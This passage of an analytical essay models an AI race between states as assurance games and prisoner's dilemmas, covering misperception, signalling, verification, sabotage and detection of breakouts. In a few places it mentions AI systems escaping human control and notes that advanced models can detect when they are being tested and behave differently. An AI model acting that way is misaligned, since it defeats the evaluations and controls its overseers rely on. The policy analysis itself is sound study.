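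The lower rows show what happens as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in every round, but acknowledge that the chance may rise as knowledge accumulates. States that held back easily when AGI was far off would then need more and more confidence in each other to keep doing so.

The size of the shared loss matters most in the last round. If both states knew which round would be the last, a loss of 8 would give them no reason to hold back in it, because no punishment could follow. Knowing this, they would have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. A loss of 24 prevents this, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round, provided that each state is at least 67% sure at that point that the other will hold back.

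## Checking whether both rivals fear the same danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out. Two governments could easily read the same surveys and reach different figures. Suppose that one state in the running example puts the shared loss at 32 and the other puts it at 8. By their own estimates, they face these payoffs:

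| | R | T | P | S | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worried state (c = 32)** | 60 | 44 | 28 | 12 | Match the rival |
| **Unworried state (c = 8)** | 60 | 68 | 52 | 36 | Race, whatever the rival does |

The unworried state always races. The worried state can work this out, so it races too, because against a racing rival it gets 28 from racing and 12 from holding back. Both end up racing even though only one has prisoner's dilemma preferences. If both had put the loss at 32, each would have held back if it was at least 50% confident that the other would too.

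Whether mutual restraint is possible depends on the less worried state's estimate of the loss. Making the more worried state more afraid changes nothing, because it gains 16 by racing back however large the loss is. Raising the less worried state's estimate from 8 to 18 would make mutual restraint possible, although at 18 it would still need to be 89% confident that its rival would hold back too.

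One state's extreme fear can affect the outcome if a second racer adds to the danger. With the payoffs that Roussel and colleagues give two equal states, a state will pause if the other does, provided it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it puts that ratio above 8.9, it will pause even if the other races. So if one state puts the ratio at 10 and the other at 1, the first pauses and the second races. Their Subversion world has the same outcome, but there it results from a lead in capability rather than a difference in belief.

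The worried state could also pay the unworried state to hold back. The unworried state gets 68 by racing alone and 60 from mutual restraint, so a payment of 10, due only while it holds back, would raise its return from restraint to 70. The worried state would be left with 50, far more than the 28 it gets from a mutual race. Such a deal needs the same kind of enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, though only against one party, and it rewards a government for seeming unconcerned.

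### Doubting the rival's fear

So far each state has known the other's estimate. In practice a government knows its own fears and has to guess at its rival's.

Suppose both states put the loss at 32, so the required trust is 50%, and each is 70% sure that the other is worried too. That would be enough if every worried state held back, but a worried rival will hold back only if it believes that the first state is worried. If the first state sees a 60% chance that a worried rival believes this, it puts the chance that the rival holds back at 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. This is below the required 50%, so the first state races. If the rival makes the same estimate, both race even though each fears the danger and thinks the other probably does too.

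The same doubt can arise one level up, if a state believes it has convinced its rival but isn't sure the rival knows this. Mutual fear is a fully secure basis for restraint only when it is common knowledge, meaning both sides know of it, both know that both know, and so on. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes a story by the economist Thomas Schelling about a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other expects him to.

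### How rare aggressors can start a race

Baliga and Sjöström turned Schelling's story into a model of an arms race. Two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. In the letters used so far, the payoffs are:

| | Rival doesn't arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State doesn't arm** | R = 0 | S = −(damage from falling behind) |
| **State arms** | T = value of being ahead − cost of arming | P = −(cost of arming) |

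Each government knows how great a burden arming would be for itself, but not for its rival. The burden depends on the money required, what else the leader wants to spend it on, and how much he or she enjoys the prestige of new weapons. Falling behind is always worse than bearing this burden, so every government will arm if it is sure that its rival will. For nearly every government, the burden also outweighs the benefit of being ahead, which makes the game an assurance game for it. For a few, the burden is so small that they arm whatever the rival does.

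These few aggressive governments lead others to arm. A government whose cost is just above the value of being ahead only slightly prefers mutual restraint, so even a small chance of facing an aggressor is enough to make it arm. A government with a slightly higher cost can anticipate this. It has to worry about both the aggressors and the governments that fear them, so it arms too. The same reasoning then applies to governments with still higher costs.

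Baliga and Sjöström prove that if a "multiplier condition" holds, the chain reaches everybody and an arms race is certain, however rare the aggressors are. The condition is that, at every possible level of cost, the damage from falling behind, multiplied by the chance that the rival's cost is below that level, is at least as large as the cost itself. A cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the maximum meets this condition.

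A similar chain can run through the running example. (The payoffs differ slightly, because there the damage from restraining alone also grows with the shared loss.) Suppose each state knows its own estimate of the loss and thinks that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere from 15 to 35. Only 5% of possible rivals put the loss below 16 and would always race. A state races if its own estimate is below 16 divided by the chance that its rival restrains:

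| Round of reasoning | Chance that the rival races | A state races if its estimate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 5% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 9% | 17.6 |
| 6 | 21% | 20.4 |
| 8 | 34% | 24.4 |
| 9 | 47% | 30.2 |
| 10 | 76% | 66.2 |

By the tenth round the figure exceeds any estimate a state could have, so every state races. The average estimate is 25, and 95% of possible states would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

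In the theory of global games, the chain of doubts came from two states making errors about one common quantity. Here the two estimates are independent, and wide uncertainty is enough to produce the chain. Narrower uncertainty can stop it. Suppose there is still a 5% chance that the rival always races, because it puts the loss at 8, but that otherwise its estimate is between 23 and 27. Even a state with an estimate of 23 needs only 70% confidence that its rival will hold back, and it has 95%. A rival that always races is as likely as before, but no other state is close enough to the margin for that risk to make it race too.

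Baliga and Sjöström add that the chain cannot start if one government's preferences are common knowledge. Suppose everybody knows that one state in the running example puts the loss at 25, while the other's estimate could still be anything from 15 to 35. The first state will hold back if it is at least 64% confident that the second will too. The second will do so in 95% of cases if it expects the first to hold back, so restraint by the first state and nearly every version of the second is an equilibrium. A government that made its own fear clear to everyone could therefore help to secure restraint without learning exactly what its rival thinks, although in this example there would still be a 5% chance that the rival would not hold back.

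### The perceptual dilemma

The psychologist S. Plous argued that something like this had happened in the nuclear arms race. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) used a survey of the United States Senate and of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, along with political declarations from both countries. Plous concluded that each side had its own inaccurate picture of the payoffs, whereas a prisoner's dilemma assumes that both sides share one payoff table.

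Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, called this a "perceptual dilemma" and defined it by three conditions. Both sides prefer mutual arms reductions (R) to every other outcome. Both rank disarming while the other side arms (S) last. And each believes the other's first choice is to arm alone (T).

In the running example, both states would put the loss at 32 while each believed that the other put it at 8. Each races because it expects the other to race, and gets 28 when it could have had 60. The rival's racing then seems to confirm each state's belief, since a rival with an estimate of 8 would also have raced. The states could go on like this for years without learning that they were in an assurance game. A state that puts the loss at 32 will race if it is less than 50% confident in its rival's restraint, so neither has to be certain of the other's bad intentions.

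The survey evidence for this error has weaknesses. Senators have reason to say they would prefer disarmament on both sides, whether or not they would vote for it, and the stand-ins for Soviet leaders may not have answered as Soviet leaders would. Plous's later study asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted. They had less reason to flatter either superpower, but no special knowledge of its intentions. These surveys can show that politicians saw the race in this way, but not what either government would have done if it had been certain that the other would disarm.

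Plous also accepted that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and claimed only that the perceptual dilemma had become the better model. Two governments developing AI could likewise start out unworried, race for good reason, and each become afraid of the danger later, while still judging the other by how it used to behave.

A perceptual dilemma needs a different remedy from a race in which one side really is unworried. Accurate information about the rival would be enough to make restraint possible in a perceptual dilemma. If the rival really is unworried, that information would only confirm that the worried state was right to race, and somebody would have to change the other government's mind or its incentives. An observer can't tell which case it is just from seeing two states race.

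### Why two governments might judge the danger differently

The simplest reason rivals might disagree about the danger is that they have seen different evidence. If a company's model escapes its controls in a test, a foreign government may never hear about it. But Abraham and colleagues distinguish between countries that lack information about each other and countries that draw different conclusions from the same information. Jervis (1988) warned that misperception could lead statesmen to see very dangerous policies as safe. More data would help a government that lacks information, but one that wants to believe it is safe can explain the data away.

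Confidence in one's own engineers is harder to deal with, because it can coexist with sincere alarm about the race. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a state 160 and can happen only if a state that raced comes first. Two governments agree that a mutual race has a 15% chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss of 24:

| Where the government thinks the danger lies | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
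| 15% risk from either state's system | 60 | 59.2 | 36 | 27.2 | Assurance game |
| 5% from its own system, 25% from its rival's | 60 | 70.4 | 36 | 16 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The payoff for a mutual race is the same in both rows. But in the second row, a state that races alone will probably win with a system it trusts, so racing alone looks much better than mutual restraint. If both governments think this way, they could sign a joint statement that the race is too dangerous and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. A state holds back when it fears what its own laboratories might build, whereas fear of what its rival might build adds to the "saviour premium", the extra incentive to finish first.

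Leaders and laggards may also respond differently to the same fear because they stand to gain different amounts from speed. If racing alone were worth 10 to the leader and 30 to the laggard, a shared loss of 24 would exceed the leader's threshold for restraint but not the laggard's. Abraham and colleagues note that one country might also be better than another at pushing the risks of unaligned AI on to others, so the two could agree on the size of the danger and still disagree about what to do.

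### Why warnings are hard to believe

If two frightened governments are racing because each doubts the other's fear, saying that they are afraid may not reassure either one, because warnings are open to the same doubt as promises of restraint. In the running example, a state that races is 16 better off if its rival restrains than if its rival also races, whether it puts the shared loss at 8 or at 32. Even an unworried state therefore has reason to issue grave warnings to encourage that restraint.

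Baliga and Sjöström attribute the general argument to the game theorist Robert Aumann and confirm part of it in their own model. In a simple scheme, governments reluctant to arm would announce that they were doves, and all the others would admit to being hawks. But admitting this would make the rival arm, so hawks would want to claim to be doves too. If the multiplier condition holds, an arms race is certain under this scheme.

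They also find a cleverer scheme that works. It divides governments into three groups by how costly arming is for them. The "very tough", with the lowest costs, include the governments that arm whatever happens. The "fairly tough" would arm on a modest suspicion but would rather match a restrained rival. The "normal" ones, who are the great majority, are the most reluctant to arm. Before choosing, each side calls itself a hawk or a dove. Only the fairly tough say "hawk". What follows depends on the two messages:

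- After two hawks, neither side arms, because each has shown that it is not one of the governments that always arm.
- After a hawk and a dove, both arm.
- After two doves, normal governments hold back and very tough ones take advantage of them.

Fairly tough governments accept more arms races in return for knowing exactly what their rival will do. Their honesty stops the chain of doubts, because a normal government that hears "dove" is facing either another normal government or a rare aggressor. If aggressors are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. But there is another equilibrium in which talks prevent the race only about half the time, and it is always possible that both sides will ignore the messages.

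The proof also requires that arming alone be worth very little, which is doubtful for AI. In the running example, a state gains 16 by racing when its rival restrains. Suppose 90% of states are normal, 5% fairly tough and 5% very tough, and consider a fairly tough state that puts the loss at 18. Compared with a mutual race, calling itself a hawk gains it 18 in the 5% of cases when its rival does the same, or 0.9 on average, while calling itself a dove and then racing gains it 16 in the 90% of cases when its rival holds back, or 14.4 on average. The state would therefore pose as a dove, as would every other state.

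Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the danger with two British attempts to limit Germany's navy. In 1912, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. Germany's response was hawkish, so Britain at least knew what to expect. In 1935, Germany signed a treaty limiting its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to respect it.

States can also have reasons to understate their fear. A government that hopes to be compensated for restraint will want to seem to need persuading. In a game of Chicken, a government that looks frightened encourages its rival to race. A calm public statement is therefore no better evidence of how much danger a government really sees than an alarmed one.

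### What could make shared fear credible

Abraham and colleagues argue that restraint will be possible only if the United States and China have robust ways to share information, establish common knowledge and verify commitments. One such way would be a joint technical assessment, in which experts from both countries examine the same evidence and publish their estimate of the risk. Each government would know that the other had seen the result. If the assessment convinced both that neither could believe the loss was below 16, the chain of doubts in the ten-round example would not start, even if the governments disagreed on the exact figure.

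But experts can only estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Political leaders have to judge how bad it would be compared with losing the race. Suppose both governments accept a joint assessment that racing adds 10 percentage points to the risk. If one puts the harm from a catastrophe at 320 and the other at 80, their expected losses are 32 and 8, the figures this section began with. The unworried state would still race, even though it agrees with its rival about the added risk. A joint assessment might also find less danger than the worried government had feared, which would weaken the case for restraint.

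Sharing data about incidents would deal more directly with overconfidence. Any government can easily warn about a rival's systems, but one that describes how its own developers lost control of a system admits a weakness and shows that it knows about it. The other side's engineers could check whether their own safeguards would have failed in the same way. That might move a government from the second row of the table on overconfidence towards the first. But incident data can't show how likely a far worse failure is, and a government can choose which incidents to share. The recipient may also conclude that its own developers wouldn't make the same mistakes.

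Third, a state could do something that an unworried state would not do. Yarhi-Milo explains that theorists count an action as costly if it uses up significant resources the state can't recover or severely limits the state's later choices.

In the running example, suppose the rival is worried and will hold back once it is convinced that the other state is worried too. A state that puts the loss at 32 gains 32 if a mutual race becomes mutual restraint. An unworried state that fakes concern and then races alone gains only 16. Giving up something worth 20 would therefore make sense for the worried state but not for the unworried one. Giving up something worth less than 16 would not be convincing, because an unworried state would still come out ahead. The larger the advantage from racing alone, the more a worried state has to sacrifice to be believed.

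Even a major sacrifice leaves some doubt about a government's motive. A government that cancels a large training run may fear the result, or it may have run short of money or chips. The sacrifice also gives no evidence about whether the rival is afraid until the rival responds.

Plous suggested that a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives could end a perceptual dilemma. A second article by Plous, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), reports an experiment that compared matching the other side's moves with opening with unconditional cooperation and then matching. If two states have both begun by arming, matching alone would keep them arming, because each would copy the other. Opening with restraint could break that cycle if the rival is willing to respond.

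The time limit matters because the state that moves first doesn't know which game it is in. If its rival is also afraid and only doubted that the first state was, a few months of visible restraint give the rival a reason to respond in kind. If the rival is unworried, it will use those months to move ahead, and the first state will have lost a few months of progress in learning this.

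## Judging offence, defence and the difference between safety and capability work

A state that holds back while its rival races might lose only some export sales, or it might lose its independence, depending on what the rival can do with a small lead in AI. The loss also depends on how soon the state notices that its rival is racing, and noticing is harder if forbidden work looks just like permitted work. Jervis similarly thought that ordinary arms races depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether offensive forces look different from defensive ones.

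### Jervis's four worlds

When attack has the advantage, a state that waits may lose before it can respond, so even peaceful states arm early, whereas when defence has the advantage, a state can fall somewhat behind and still be safe. If offensive and defensive forces look different, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive ones, and an aggressor's purchases give its neighbours warning. Woodrow Wilson tried to create such a difference before the United States entered the First World War. He wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the stern, so that they couldn't start a fight.

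RAND's payoff table can show how the two conditions combine. A defensive advantage raises the value of second place, because a loser that can defend itself has less to fear. (The winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model plays a similar role.) Suppose first place stays at 100 and the shared loss at 24, while second place is worth 60 if defence has the advantage and −10 if attack does. The speed gain, which is also what a deceived state loses, is then 8 if defence has the advantage and 22 if attack does.

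Suppose also that a state never notices a racing rival in time if forbidden work looks like permitted work, but does so 75% of the time if the two look different. A state that notices in time races back and loses nothing. As in the repeated game, the required trust is g ÷ c multiplied by the chance that the state responds too late:

| | Forbidden work looks like permitted work | Forbidden work looks different |
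|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | 92% ("doubly dangerous") | 23% (aggression is possible, but gives warning) |
| **Defence has the advantage** | 33% (states may arm out of fear, but can be safe together) | 8% ("doubly stable") |

The descriptions in brackets follow Jervis, while the percentages depend on the invented inputs. A visible difference between safety and capability work can make an agreement workable even in a prisoner's dilemma. If second place were worth −40, the speed gain would be 28, which is more than the shared loss. No amount of trust would then make restraint worthwhile if cheating always went unnoticed, but with a 75% chance of noticing it in time, 29% trust would be enough.

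Writers disagree about which world AI belongs in. The essay *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* applies the scheme to developers' choice between making AI safer and making it more capable, and puts today's AI in the doubly dangerous world. Katzke and Futerman's argument fits the top right-hand cell, because they assume superintelligence would allow a decisive attack but think a project to build it would be easy to recognise.

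*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, contains arguments for placing AI in the bottom left-hand cell. The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive and guesses that AI will favour defence in conventional war. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are almost impossible to tell apart. A reader who agreed with Fearon about defence but with Katzke and Futerman about visibility would instead put AI in the doubly stable world.

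### Turning a lead into an attack

A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. That is why North Korea, despite its tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. Fearon argues that a state with advanced AI could escape this threat only by disarming its rival in a single strike or building a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If an attack took 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the attack would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender could make this harder with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city or a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon.

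Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war because better surveillance and targeting are most dangerous to troops crossing open ground. He allows for exceptions. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that could shut down an enemy's communications while protecting its own might also gain a large advantage for a time.

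Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will help attackers, perhaps by designing biological weapons or finding submarines. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon himself has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. His case is most convincing for systems only moderately better than human experts, and weakest for the superintelligence that advocates of racing have in mind.

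Even if Fearon is right, coming second could be expensive, since nuclear weapons protect a country's territory but not its share of world markets. But it would be less frightening. The required trust is 33% when second place is worth 60, as in the table above, compared with 67% when it is worth 20.

That result depends on the shared loss staying at 24. If the limits on what a state can do with AI also halved the harm from an uncontrolled system, the shared loss would be 12 and the required trust would be 67% again. Some of Fearon's limits would apply to both, since an AI acting on its own would also need factories and equipment and couldn't rehearse a complicated attack. But the threat of nuclear retaliation, which deters governments because they have cities to lose, wouldn't deter an uncontrolled AI in the same way. The limits he describes therefore probably reduce the prize more than the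 danger, which favours restraint. Fearon doesn't draw this conclusion, and says he has no considered view on the threat from AI systems with their own agency.

### Telling a superintelligence project from civilian AI

Inspectors need to see enough to know that a state is keeping an agreement, but a state won't admit them if they would also learn how to attack it. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this problem depends on two features of a technology. If its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If it is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

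| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: states can verify limits without looking too closely |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: close inspection is needed but reveals little else | Drones, cyber weapons and AI: the "dead zone" |

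Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapon technologies and found that states had failed to agree on limits for almost all of those in the dead zone. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to restrict anti-satellite weapons, but many civilian space systems can double as weapons. Even a net for clearing debris resembles a device for bringing down satellites. Proposals to inspect AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants face a similar difficulty. Inspectors who visit a nuclear power station learn little about a country's conventional forces, but to check a general-purpose AI model they might need access to its algorithms and training data.

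Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general belongs in the dead zone, but make an exception for superintelligence. Building it would take the largest data centres, whose chips observers can identify as AI chips. They also argue that a system nobody has built yet cannot be part of the economy, so controlling its development would expose few secrets. States could reduce the exposure further by training large models in separate buildings from those that run military AI.

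This argument gives more reason to think that observers could detect a large project than that they could identify its purpose. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but companies also want such centres for ordinary commercial models, so an observer can't tell from its size whether the owner hopes to build superintelligence. The chips, data centres and engineers needed to build superintelligence are also already part of the economy, even though superintelligence itself would not be until it existed.

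An agreement could avoid the question of purpose by forbidding every training run above a certain size. Forbidden work would then differ visibly from permitted work, but companies would have to give up large commercial models as well. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this visible difference could disappear if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms let them build superintelligence with much less computing power.

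States have created visible differences before. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they were putting missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. For AI, Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would require military systems to carry digital watermarks or run on special hardware.

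Watermarking might help with limits on AI weapons, but it would do less for a pause. A state building superintelligence in secret would leave the watermark off, so the cartel would still need audits to find unmarked systems. The cartel would also draw the line between military and civilian AI, even though a civilian system could escape human control too.

### Telling safety research from capability research

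Most proposals for a pause would stop work that makes AI more capable and let safety research continue, so that the danger is smaller when the pause ends. But the two kinds of work often involve the same methods and experiments, as *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas* points out, and outsiders may be unable to tell which an organisation is really investing in.

Safety work can overlap with capability work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful as products. Tests for dangerous abilities overlap with capability work too. To learn whether a model can break into computers, testers have to draw out its best hacking, and a government that wants a cyber weapon would do the same.

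Safety scores can also rise without any improvement in safety. A model may score higher on a test of truthfulness because it has more knowledge, so a developer could report progress on safety when it had only made its model more capable. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. A better score might therefore mean only that a model has become better at recognising tests.

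Suppose that two states in the running example agree to stop racing but allow safety research, and that some of this research also increases capability. A state that secretly concentrates on the dual-purpose part gets half of the usual speed gain. The outcome depends on how much danger this adds:

| What a state does if it cheats | Speed gain | Shared loss | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
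| Races openly | 16 | 24 | 60 | 52 | 36 | 20 | Assurance game |
| Dual-purpose research, half the danger | 8 | 12 | 60 | 56 | 48 | 40 | Assurance game |
| Dual-purpose research, a quarter of the danger | 8 | 6 | 60 | 62 | 54 | 46 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the last row, both states would rather keep the agreement than see both abuse it, but each does better by abusing it whatever the other does, because the research adds more to speed than to danger. Research that makes AI both more capable and easier to control fits this description well, so the safety work most worth allowing may also tempt states most to cheat. In this example, fear of losing control is enough to stop an open race, but it doesn't stop a state from getting ahead through research it labels as safety work.

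If the research reduced the danger overall, there would be no reason to forbid it, but each state would still worry about the advantage it gave the other. Sharing the results would remove much of that advantage, but it would also help both states build stronger systems sooner. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that sharing technology can calm a rival's suspicions while increasing its ability to attack.

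Alternatively, the agreement could let safety researchers work on existing models but forbid them to train larger ones. Inspectors could then check the size of a training run without judging a researcher's motives. This would prevent some useful experiments, though, since a method that controls today's models may fail on stronger ones. It also wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms during the pause and using them as soon as it ended.

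### Sabotage as a third move

A state that fears falling behind can also try to slow its rival, for example by hacking its computers or damaging its data centres. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes this option in its model of the race between the United States and China. In the simplest version, which the two states play once, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma and ends in mutual sabotage.

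The running example can show how sabotage might undo an assurance game. (The numbers are again invented, not Root's.) Suppose that a state can race and also sabotage its rival, at a cost of 4. This raises its chance of coming first from 70% to 90% against a restrained rival, and from 50% to 70% against one that only races. If both sabotage, each has an even chance. With a shared loss of 24, the state's payoffs are:

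| | Rival restrains | Rival races | Rival races and sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 60 | 20 | 4 |
| **State races** | 52 | 36 | 20 |
| **State races and sabotages** | 64 | 48 | 32 |

Without the bottom row and last column, which add sabotage, this is the familiar assurance game. When sabotage is available, it is each state's best move whatever the rival does, and both end up with 32 when they could have had 60. Sabotage makes a lone racer more likely to win, so it takes more danger to deter a state from racing alone, and the restraint threshold rises from 16 to 28.

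Root then adds the possibility that AGI will produce "wonder weapons", lets the states play repeatedly, and allows pre-emptive strikes. Each change makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition made restraint easier in Abraham and colleagues' model. Sabotage may explain the difference, because a state crippled early is less able to punish its rival later.

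Root's last version includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others, which could make cooperation possible. In the running example, raising the shared loss from 24 to 32 similarly makes mutual restraint an equilibrium again, because sabotaging a restrained rival then brings 56 while mutual restraint still brings 60. But each state would have to be 88% confident of the other's restraint, compared with 50% if sabotage were impossible. The cooperation Root describes also supports non-proliferation, so it might mean keeping AGI from others rather than giving it up.

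### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Sabotage could also protect an agreement if states used it only against a rival that raced. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

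Such a threat could work even on governments that aren't much afraid of losing control. With a shared loss of 8, the running example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone brings 68 (T) and mutual restraint brings 60 (R). Suppose successful sabotage puts the two states back on equal terms, but the racer has wasted an investment of 20 and so gets 40. Restraint is the better choice if racing carries more than a 29% chance of successful sabotage. The threat lowers T below R, as fear of catastrophe does in an assurance game.

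The rival has to notice the project, dare to attack it and succeed, and the combined chance must reach 29%. If it has an even chance of noticing and an even chance of daring, the combined chance is at most 25%, and the state races. Critics doubt that the rival would dare or succeed. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Mueller observes that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively, and that attacks small enough for the attacker to deny may not achieve much.

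Desperation could make the threat more believable. Mueller recalls that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 because the alternative looked worse, and thinks China's leaders might feel the same way if they were about to lose the race decisively. But a threat that becomes credible only once a government is desperate may come too late to stop the project, and carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers.

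States must also identify the right project to sabotage, because deterrence works only if restraint keeps a state safe from attack. Suppose a racing state faces a 50% chance of successful sabotage. Racing alone is then worth 54, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. But if a state that keeps the agreement also faces a 40% chance of losing 20 to a mistaken attack, restraint is worth only 52, and racing alone becomes the better choice. Such mistakes would be more likely if a superintelligence project looked like ordinary civilian AI.

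States would also try to protect themselves. They could conceal their AI facilities, but this would make it harder for a rival to tell whether an agreement was holding. Mueller mentions that a state could instead leave its data centres exposed, to reassure its rival that the rival could stop it. He doubts that this would be easy in the United States, where many private companies own the facilities, and he points out that a state cannot maximise both its own protection and its rival's reassurance.

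*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whichever country is ahead. The paper doesn't propose this as a way to slow the race, but it could make restraint safer, because a country that can withstand a rival's lead loses less if the rival deceives it. Mueller notes elsewhere that most measures to protect an AI industry add little offensive power, so they need not alarm the other side. But they would also make the industry harder to sabotage, which would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

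## Working out the detection and warning time an agreement needs

A state that keeps an agreement to hold back risks a breakout, a secret advance by the other party. Its loss depends on whether it finds out early enough to resume racing on equal terms. Call the chance that it finds out in time d. In the table of Jervis's four worlds, d was 75% when forbidden work looked different from permitted work. Whether 75% is enough depends on how much the two states fear losing control, and whether d can stay that high depends on how quickly a cheat could catch up.

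### Deterring a cheat and reassuring a partner

Suppose the shared loss is 8, which makes the running example a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint brings 60, and a breakout that nobody notices brings 68. If the other state notices in time, both end up racing and the cheat gets 52. When those two results are equally likely, cheating brings 60 on average, no more than restraint does. In general, the threat of detection makes restraint at least as good as cheating when

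d ≥ 1 − (c ÷ g)

An agreement therefore needs a 50% chance of timely detection if the shared loss is 8, a 25% chance if it is 12, and no detection if it is 16. Abraham and colleagues note that punishment can work only if countries can detect cheating.

When the loss is above 16, the purpose of inspections is to reassure each side. Katzke and Futerman point out that verification, unlike a binding commitment, leaves the payoffs unchanged and works by raising each side's confidence in the other.

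For example, a state that puts the loss at 24 needs to be 67% confident that its rival will hold back. If it starts at 40% and an inspection that would expose half of all breakouts finds nothing, its confidence should rise to 57%. A second, independent inspection that also finds nothing should raise it to 73%, which is enough. If the loss were 8, these inspections wouldn't persuade the state to hold back, because it would gain 8 by racing undetected even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

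Timely detection also protects a state that trusts the wrong rival. As in the examples of repeated play and Jervis's four worlds, the required trust shrinks in proportion to the chance of responding too late:

required trust = (1 − d) × (g ÷ c)

The results for three levels of shared loss are:

| Chance of timely detection (d) | Required trust (c = 8) | Required trust (c = 16) | Required trust (c = 24) |
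|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Restraint impossible | 100% | 67% |
| 25% | Restraint impossible | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 90% | 20% | 10% | 7% |

Two states that fear the loss less can still reach an agreement, but they need a much better chance of detecting violations in time. To bring the required trust down to 50%, they need a 75% chance of timely detection if they put the loss at 8, 50% if they put it at 16, and 25% if they put it at 24. At 32, they need no detection.

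A cheat can choose where to cheat, so a high average detection rate isn't enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest point in the system. If inspectors would catch 90% of secret training runs in declared data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones, a cheat would use a hidden one and d would be about 30%. That is too low for any agreement at a loss of 8, but at a loss of 24 it still reduces the required trust from 67% to 47%.

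### What counts as in time

Inspectors provide no protection if they discover a breakout only after it has succeeded, even if they are certain to discover it. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, recalls that the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted verification to allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. O'Neill thinks this was the right standard because it concerned the consequences of cheating. Reagan officials instead wanted evidence that left little room for doubt.

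The response window runs from the start of a breakout until the other state can no longer counter it. Gan cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters, and taking countermeasures. A state has to finish all three within the window.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures the stability of an agreement by how much the first state to cheat would improve its chance of winning. In its running example, an undetected breakout raises that chance from 50% to 70%. If the other state catches half of all breakouts in time, the average improvement is 10 percentage points instead of 20. According to the paper, a cheat might have only hours to do something decisive if verification worked almost in real time. The paper adds that some types of agreement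 would reduce the risk of catastrophe more than others, so the most stable agreement may not be the safest.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan works out what deterrence would cost. His two states have the payoffs introduced earlier: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for racing alone, 1.0 for a mutual race and 0.6 for holding back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. One state leads and the other follows six months behind. They move in this order:

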